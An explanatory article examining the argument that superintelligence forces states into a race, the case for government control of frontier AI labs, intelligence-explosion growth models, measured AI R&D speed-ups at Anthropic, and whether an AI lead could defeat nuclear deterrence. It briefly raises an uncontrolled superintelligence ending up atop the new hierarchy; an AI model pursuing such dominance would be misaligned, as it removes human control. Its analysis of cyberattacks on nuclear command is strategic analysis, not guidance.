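# The superintelligence race between states and government control of frontier AI labs

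## What is the argument that superintelligence forces states into a race?

Some writers predict, and others urge, a race between states to build superintelligence, which is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that whoever builds it first could dominate every other country, including nuclear powers, so no government can risk letting a rival build it first. Private companies build the most capable AI today, and some of these writers also argue that governments should take charge of those companies if the technology is that important militarily.

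Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary slightly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires parity with the most competent humans, while a Lawfare article requires complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training produces a large file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

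An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still.

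### From Bostrom's project to Aschenbrenner's state

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what such a loop might mean for power. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency that can block any threat to its own supremacy. This could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. A technical breakthrough could create a singleton, because an agency that pulls far enough ahead in AI can use its superiority to stop anyone else from catching up. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton, set up beforehand, might prevent a single state from gaining such a lead and using it to harm the rest of humanity. He did not present the lead as a goal for states.

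His book *Superintelligence* (2014) called this lead a "decisive strategic advantage". *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes the definition, under which a project has such an advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state with this advantage could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

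Whether anyone gains a decisive advantage depends on the gap between first and second place. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for a reading group, sets out Bostrom's central point that a faster takeoff widens this gap. In his historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Some made-up growth rates show the effect for a project with a three-month lead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 per cent ahead, which is not decisive. If it doubles every week, the same three-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 8,000.

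The argument depends heavily on that speed, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a guest passage in Grace's post. New technologies normally spread before a small group can exploit them alone. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought unlikely. A state that already controls a large share of the world's industry would need a much smaller jump, which is partly why the argument looks different for states.

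Bostrom described a race between projects, some of them possibly quite small. States had a lesser role, as large powers that might foresee an intelligence explosion and want to monitor the builders or take control of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner made states the main competitors. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays that remains the fullest statement of the argument that superintelligence forces states into a race. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, as The New Atlantis reported in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Similar language has since reached the top of American politics. A congressional commission called in late 2024 for a programme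 to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### The premises behind the race

Aschenbrenner spreads his argument over several chapters and does not number its steps. It comes down to five premises:

1. AI that automates AI research will speed progress sharply.
2. The first state to reach superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
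3. Rival states know this, or soon will, and will try to get there first.
4. Coming second is intolerable, so the contest is zero-sum.
5. Private labs cannot secure, fund or govern such a technology.

Premise 1 puts numbers on Good's loop. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner observes that AI researchers work entirely on computers, where they read the literature, think up experiments, run them and interpret the results. Because the job needs no robots or laboratory bench, AI could take it over well before it could do everything else. By then, he calculates, there will be enough chips to run something like 100 million human-researcher-equivalents, compared with the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading lab in 2024. Better algorithms had been adding about half an order of magnitude of effective computing power a year, which is roughly a tripling. Ten years at that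 rate come to five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold gain. He expects automated researchers to progress about ten times faster and so make that gain in one year.

He expects a million times the research effort to speed up progress only tenfold, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and the automated ones would have no more of it than the humans had. He considers this the most important bottleneck. But he thinks automated researchers could get at least ten times more out of the same machines by checking every line of code, trying things at small scale first and guessing well which experiments are worth running. He also grants that ideas get harder to find. But by his rough count, algorithms had improved a hundredfold in four years while the relevant staff at a given lab grew perhaps tenfold, and he infers that each round of progress would add more research capacity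 than the next round needs. He thinks an overnight intelligence explosion is implausible and mainly expects it to take about a year, or a few years at most. He also sketches a more gradual schedule, in which AI research runs at 1.5 to 2 times its normal pace in 2026–27, three times in 2027–28 and ten times in 2028–29.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that faster research would lead to military power. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, time to entrench, and roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors and tank sights, none of it beyond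 comprehension. He then supposes that superintelligent researchers would compress a century of military development into less than a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal ten years or more of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would match the gap of 1991.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in superintelligence would overcome even nuclear deterrence, which normally protects a state from an attacker with better conventional weapons. Improved sensors could locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, he thinks a lead of months might suffice, perhaps through hacking that shuts down the other side's forces before anyone has built new weapons.

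Premise 3 is about what other states come to believe. In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet grasped what AGI would mean, and he rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs. He expected the same developments to convince both Beijing and Washington of AGI's importance: dramatic leaps in capability every year, rapidly growing revenues, and the first automation of software engineers. He thought China could then outbuild the United States. It could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough for very large training runs, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. It could also steal the algorithms or the model weights. The premise assumes that states are rational actors that put survival first, as *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024)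 spells out.

Aschenbrenner argues against settling for second place on both military and political grounds. The leader could disarm every other state. A dictator with superintelligence could also staff the police and army with perfectly obedient robots and screen every citizen for dissent. This would prevent the coups and uprisings that ended earlier dictatorships, so defeat might be permanent.

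He also doesn't expect a treaty to hold. He notes that the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither would have gained much by cheating and building more. Under an AI agreement, the reward for cheating would be enormous if a few months of secret work could bring total superiority, and each side would know that the other knew this.

### Zero-sum, winner-takes-all, or a contest both can lose

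In the strict sense, the term "zero-sum" in premise 4 means that whatever one side gains, the other loses. No outcome is better or worse for both sides than another, so they have nothing to bargain about. People also use the term loosely for any contest with one winner.

In a winner-takes-all contest, by contrast, only one side gets the prize, but the two sides' combined gain or loss can vary. Suppose two firms each spend 6 million dollars chasing a patent worth 10 million. The winner gains 4 million and the loser loses 6 million, so together they are 2 million worse off than if neither had competed. If they had tossed a coin for the patent instead, one would have gained the full 10 million and the other would have lost nothing, so both had reason to want that deal beforehand. Other winner-takes-all contests can end with both sides losing everything, as when two drivers race to cross a narrow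 bridge and both crash into the river.

Aschenbrenner describes the race in more than one of these ways. He treats it as winner-takes-all when he writes that those who have superintelligence will have complete dominance over those who do not. But he would also offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. Washington would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for safety norms and limits on proliferation. This deal would leave both sides better off than a last-ditch war would, so the contest it assumes is not strictly zero-sum.

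He also writes that in a neck-and-neck race neither side could pause to check that its systems were safe, and that even the winner's victory would probably be pyrrhic, with the world on the brink of self-destruction. He therefore wants a lead of two years rather than two months, which would let the leading country, for instance, stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to work on safety.

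Others give this danger more weight than Aschenbrenner does. Rendall and colleagues describe a race that at most one party could win and all humanity could lose. The review *The Leopold Model* argues that everyone loses if the builders continue without solving alignment (the problem of making AI reliably do what its makers intend), and adds that Aschenbrenner agrees this is the default outcome. The reviewer and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether his plan improves the odds enough.

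### The case against leaving it to the labs

Premises 1 to 4 could all be true even if private firms built the technology well. Premise 5 is about the firms, and Aschenbrenner's argument for it is mostly about theft.

In *Lock Down the Labs* he says a lab must protect both its model weights and its algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs behind the next generation of models. He thought those secrets could be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power, and that one could pick them up at San Francisco parties. Google DeepMind, which he thought had perhaps the best security of any lab, had placed itself at level 0 on a scale where a lab needs level 4 to have even a chance of resisting the most capable states. He reports one security expert's estimate that, even after a private crash programme, a lab would probably still lose its weights to China if China made stealing them its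 top priority, and that only something like a government project could cut the chance of theft to single-digit percentages. Governments can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard a data centre like a military base. He worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, because the thief could then start its own and the American lead would vanish.

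In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner also argues that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in existence, no chief executive should control it alone, just as none should control the nuclear arsenal. He adds that its owner might even be able to overthrow the government. Constitutional checks on armies have lasted for centuries, whereas he says the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested. He also doubts the labs on safety. A company in a commercial race cannot easily slow down by itself, so somebody has to coordinate a pause.

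The need for government money is the part of his case that he argues least. He expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, but he doesn't show at length that private capital would fall short. *The AI guys meet national security*, written by a critic the week after his case appeared, breaks the case into steps and lists as a separate step the claim that investment on this scale will likely require the government to coordinate or finance it.

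A writer in War on the Rocks (2025) later repeated the essay's complaint about the labs. Responding to a call for more disclosure by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the writer argued that transparency alone solves little while labs that may be building superintelligence still run as ordinary technology businesses, and that they should be treated as strategic national assets.

### Which premises each conclusion needs

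Two conclusions follow, and they lean on different premises.

| Premise | The state should race | The state should take charge of the labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated research speeds progress sharply | Yes: at a slow pace, followers have time to catch up | Partly: at a slow pace, ordinary regulation might do |
| 2. The first state gains a decisive strategic advantage | Yes: this is the prize | Yes, or something close to it: otherwise AI is one more industry |
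| 3. Rivals will try to get there first | Yes: without rivals there is nobody to race | Only for the argument from espionage |
| 4. Coming second is intolerable | Yes: otherwise a state could settle for second place | No |
| 5. Private labs are not up to the task | No | Yes |

Somebody can therefore accept one conclusion and reject the other. A government that trusts its companies could race by giving them cheap power and quick permits and by restricting chip exports. A government that doesn't want a race might still take control of the labs because it fears a private owner having that much power or wants to be able to stop development. Aschenbrenner accepts both conclusions and thinks they reinforce each other, because a country can't keep its lead if spies can copy its labs' work.

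He writes that his main claim about the labs, the second conclusion, is descriptive: some kind of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028 whether people like it or not, more probably through defence contracts and a joint venture than through literal nationalization. He also recommends such a project as the only sane option among poor ones. Either the prediction or the recommendation could be right even if the other is wrong.

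The case for racing also assumes that the winning state can control what it has built. The critic's list in *The AI guys meet national security* ends with this assumption, stated wryly: superintelligence may doom everyone "but we can probably handle that". Aschenbrenner regards control as an unsolved technical problem and hopes that a long enough lead will give the winner time to solve it. Rendall and colleagues observe that if time runs out first, the AI itself might be at the top of the new hierarchy. Although this doubt weakens the case for racing, it strengthens Aschenbrenner's case for government control of the labs, because the harder superintelligence is to control, the less reason he sees to leave it with a start-up.

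## Would an intelligence explosion turn a short lead into a long one?

A lead of a few months decides the race only if no rival can close the gap in time. That depends on how much AI research speeds up once AI systems do most of it, and on how easily a follower can copy the leader's work.

### How better AI could speed up AI research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine how Good's loop might run inside a frontier lab as AI systems add to the research workforce. The paper came out in September and has 22 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They focus on software (algorithms, code and training data). A lab can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years because they require new factories.

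OpenAI could have enough chips to run millions of automated AI researchers. Its chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If a researcher's daily work takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million and includes Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems.

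A huge workforce speeds up progress once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even though ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this balance with a parameter called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much work a lab gets out of the same chips.

Suppose a lab has put 100 researcher-years into its software and now runs 100 automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips. It needs a year to double its cumulative effort. The next doubling takes 200 researcher-years, which is twice as much work, and r determines how many researchers the lab has by then:

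- If r is 2, efficiency has doubled twice and the same chips run 400 researchers. They finish in six months, and the doubling after that takes three.
- If r is 1, the chips run 200 researchers, who need another year. So does every later doubling.
- If r is 0.5, efficiency has risen by a factor of only 1.41. The lab has 141 researchers, who need 17 months, and the doubling after that takes two years.

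Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. (The example upgrades the researchers only once per doubling. Upgrading them continuously shortens the times but leaves the pattern alone.)

Chan and colleagues derive the same threshold from a standard growth equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, E grows in proportion to A, so dA/dt becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The growth rate then rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β must exceed 1.

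Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, research runs ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

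That figure is uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for two of the three subfields include values of r well below 1. If the difference between λ and β were half as large, the same arithmetic would give about 32 months instead of 17, and the software would have to improve about 130,000-fold in that time instead of 360-fold. Nobody knows whether a 130,000-fold improvement is possible. The historical data also come from years when labs were adding chips very quickly, so the estimates may overstate r by attributing hardware gains to software. But most estimates leave out improvements that labs make after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

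### What a four-month lead would be worth

Suppose a leader's research suddenly becomes ten times faster, and a rival four months behind makes the same jump four months later. Both run into the same ceiling, 100 months of ordinary progress above the leader's starting point. The table gives each side's position in months of ordinary progress.

| Calendar month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
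| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 (ceiling) | 60 | 40 |
| 12 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 14 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The follower stays four calendar months behind the leader throughout. But while both sides move at ten times the old pace, those four months represent 40 months of progress at the old pace. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at the old pace, the leader's efficiency advantage grows from a factor of about 1.9 to a factor of about 470. The follower then closes the whole gap within four months after the leader hits the ceiling.

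A leader that wants lasting superiority would have to act before the gap closes, by disarming the rival, stopping its project or building something the rival can't match later. In this example the leader has about ten months, from month 4 to month 14, and the gap shrinks during the last four. The example doesn't address whether better AI would make any of these actions possible against a nuclear power.

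The example favors the follower because it gives both sides the same chips. If the follower had fewer and its research ran only five times faster, it would be 70 months behind when the leader reached the ceiling, and it would need another 14 months to catch up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several limits that could stall progress, such as those of a type of chip, of neural networks or of the available training data. An explosion could therefore stop well short of the highest possible intelligence, and two explosions could stop at different levels. A follower with worse hardware might stay behind permanently, or one with a better design might overtake the leader.

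Like Bostrom, Ord thinks a faster pace would widen the gap between a leader and a rival close behind. He points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would be enough, without runaway growth, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### How much faster research had become by late 2026

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on automated research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Neither figure measures how much faster research became. A lab can automate nearly all of its coding and speed up only a little if coding was not the main constraint.

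Staff surveys are meant to measure speed more directly, but they are a weak guide. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR thought the survey in it gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR also complained that the report left out the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do the whole job.

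In a later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers estimated that the model had made them roughly four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that gain, or roughly a 40-fold increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this conversion. Its author guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, and would expect far more than a doubling at 40 times. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa started instead from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors were merging per day, which was eight times what it had been before AI. He argued that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

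Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop has become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if labs added no more staff or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built by the research group Epoch AI. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that a given percentage increase in effort yields the same percentage increase in efficiency.
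2. Across past models, multiplying computing power by about 2.7 goes with a gain of 6.5 points on the index. They assume that better software has the same effect as more computing power.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that stretch, the gain per point was about 9 per cent.

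On these numbers, the loop was not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But they also believe the gain per point has been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate what the newest models add. They call the calibration very rough, partly because labs publish almost nothing about how much they spend running AI for research.

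Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

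METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to the main estimate, quoted in the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

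The August and November findings sound contradictory, but both put the speed-up close to two times, and METR's interval extends well to either side. The main difference is that an outsider had since examined unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still attribute the rise to a single jump at Mythos, after which the old pace resumed. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. The result also surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

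Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that AI was speeding up the research but that it was hard to say by exactly how much. He also cited METR's view that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

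If the estimate is right, a four-month lead at Anthropic's pace in late 2026 equaled about eight months of progress at the older pace, far less than 40. This speed-up happened while people still directed the research, whereas the models built on r start from full automation.

### What could hold the loop back

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the company as a whole progressed about twice as fast. Either they overstate their gains, or they spend much of the time they save waiting for something else.

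Computing power is the most likely bottleneck, and Aschenbrenner also considered it the most important one. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available rule out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. A small experiment may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but labs already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and better methods might let them extrapolate further. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, which counts against the bottleneck objection for now. However, thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

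The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among what may be the strongest critiques. He argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth, because ideas get harder to find, a single component that stops improving can hold up everything else, and hardware has physical limits. The history of chip-making, farming and drug development supports his first point, since keeping up the same rate of progress in these fields has taken ever more researchers.

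The models already account for ideas getting harder to find, through β. The dispute is over whether an automated workforce would grow faster than ideas get harder. In older industries such as farming, the product did not do the research, since a better tractor doesn't breed the next variety of wheat. Thorstad's objection is strongest against the confident versions of the argument, because the estimates of r are too imprecise to show that the workforce would grow faster.

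His point about stuck components matches one in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose two processes each take half of the computing time needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that one a thousand times more efficient, total computing time falls only by about half. Progress is fast at first, then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

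AI progress might speed up only in areas where AI can check its own results quickly, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in such narrow skills more likely in the near term than a general one. Brinsa describes METR's finding as being about well-specified tasks, so it is consistent with either a narrow or a general acceleration. The difference matters for the race between states because a country could be years ahead in optimizing algorithms and only months ahead in work that needs laboratories, factories or judgement.

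Ord's main objection is mathematical. In the usual equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, but Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, and each round takes time, which he calls the generation time. To reach infinity, the rounds would have to keep getting shorter without limit, as they do in a toy model by Ray Solomonoff (1985). In that model, computers double in speed after two years, and each further doubling takes automated researchers half as long as the last. The rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. If no round can be shorter than a week, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

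Ord thinks labs are very unlikely to be able to bring the generation time close to zero. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. Some loops, such as a model rewriting the software around it, take only seconds, but they affect a small part of the process and probably run out of gains quickly. He finds it plausible that growth in an explosion would speed up as machines replace people, then settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. The leader in the table above follows roughly this course, so his argument rules out the most extreme gaps, but a rival who is four months behind could still fall further behind.

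Ord shows that data over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion unless one assumes a particular form for the growth curve. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

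### How far behind the followers are, and how they catch up

Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 Epoch AI study, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, while the maker of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so the four-month lag gives a rough idea of the gap between the United States and China, though the study compares ways of releasing models rather than countries.

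The figure also leaves out models that companies haven't released. The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs had ended between July and October. If a company holds back its best model for three months, a rival four months behind the company's public releases is seven months behind its best model. A lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have more reason to hold models back, because it might earn more by using its best model for research than by selling access to it.

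Followers stay close partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This reproduces much of the strong model's behaviour without repeating the research behind it. Distillation needs access to the outputs, so it can help a follower catch up with the best model on the market but not with a better one that a rival keeps for internal use. A gap that has stayed at four months while the leaders sold access to their best models might therefore grow once they stop.

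A follower can also steal the weights of unreleased models, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. In the example above, a follower that stole the leader's weights in month 8 would immediately close a 40-month gap.

After that, how long the follower stayed level would depend on how many chips each side had. With a tenth of the leader's chips, the follower could run only a tenth as many copies of the stolen AI researcher and a tenth as many experiments, so the leader would pull ahead again until the next theft. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI does all the work of improving itself and only computing power limits the pace. In that scenario, stolen weights would be worth most to a state that already had large data centres.

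Weights also don't include the methods that produced them. A thief could run the model and adapt it, but would still have to work out how to train its successor, perhaps with the stolen model's help. Anthropic evidently thinks even an outline of those methods is worth protecting. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and McCandlish said revealing what drives the acceleration would risk giving others a roadmap.

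## Would superintelligence cancel other states' military power?

Premise 2 is that the first state to reach superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. For this to be true, that state would have to turn its research lead into power that other states, including nuclear-armed ones, could not resist. It could try to outgrow every rival economically, disable their forces by hacking, or defeat nuclear deterrence by destroying their weapons before launch or shooting down their missiles.

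Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, meaning that enough of a state's weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker in return. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would have to undermine this deterrent to give its owner a decisive advantage. They add that the increase in military capability would have to be very fast or sudden, because rivals could match a gradual increase with their own projects.

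### Outgrowing every rival

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would speed up science and industry so much that wealth would shift heavily towards the country that built it. Growth alone would bring dominance only if that country pulled very far ahead and its wealth gave it power over its rivals.

Some countries already have far larger economies than their nuclear-armed rivals, but this gives them only limited power over those rivals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace co-wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article on AI and nuclear weapons, with Nikita Lalwani. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States and South Korea together have about a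 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea. Even so, the United States has little power to dictate to Russia or North Korea on the matters they care about most.

A lead of that size would also take years to build. Suppose two countries start level, and superintelligence lets one grow by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent. The first would need almost 12 years to become 15 times as rich as the second, and nearly 30 years to become 1,000 times as rich. Even if its economy doubled every year, it would need about four years to reach the smaller lead and ten to reach the larger.

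The political scientist James Fearon explains why wealth gives a state so little power over a nuclear-armed one. His chapter, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the side with more people and factories had the advantage. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy the cities without defeating the army first. North Korea has 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

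Fearon compares contests before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake. A rival that keeps a modest nuclear force able to survive an attack therefore doesn't need to match the leader's growth. Even North Korea can afford such a force.

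But this protects a state only where that state would credibly risk nuclear war, and it does not protect countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Fearon accepts that the first users of AI on the battlefield might seize territory of marginal value, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting might also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for most countries than for the United States and China.

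### Disabling an enemy's networks

Hacking needs few new factories or weapons, so it could turn a lead in AI into military power faster than the other routes. To give the attacker dominance over a nuclear state, a cyberattack would have to disable that state's weapons, or the networks that carry launch orders, before the state noticed and responded, and the damage would have to last.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, but also the most uncertain. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 separate systems, and some states' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. An attacker couldn't rehearse on the real networks, because the target might mistake a rehearsal for the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model of those networks, built from what it knew about some of the most secret systems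 in the world.

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if an attack killed the leadership. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might mainly give the attacker time to find and destroy the weapons. Fearon similarly concludes that the victim would eventually restore its communications, so the attacker would have to follow up with force or overthrow the government.

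A rival can prepare by cutting its nuclear systems off from outside networks more thoroughly, running backups on different software and keeping codes on paper. It can do most of this without advanced AI. AI should also help defenders find intruders, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Fearon does allow that a state able to clear its own networks of intruders while disabling its enemy's networks could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while. If both sides had such tools, he thinks they might make war slightly less likely, because neither side could trust its own equipment enough to start a complicated operation.

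### Finding every weapon or stopping every missile

According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, if Aschenbrenner were right that superintelligence could find and disable hidden nuclear weapons, the first country with AGI would soon be the only one with nuclear weapons, and could demand tribute from other countries or annex them. The commentary leaves open whether he is right, and suggests that arsenals might prove quite resistant. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) takes the danger more seriously, arguing that a first strike that crippled the enemy's nuclear forces could start and end a war between great powers in hours.

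Submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and some submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. Missile launchers on trucks are more exposed. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI is good at finding patterns in such data, so it could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search. Defenders can respond with decoys, nets over roads and anti-satellite weapons, and several of these measures are cheap and old-fashioned.

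The attacker would also need to destroy almost every target at once. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to 80,000 Hours. If the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and each attempt were independent, its chance of destroying all of them would be only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per target, the chance rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. Real attempts would not be independent, because one unnoticed flaw in the detection software could let a whole class of weapons survive.

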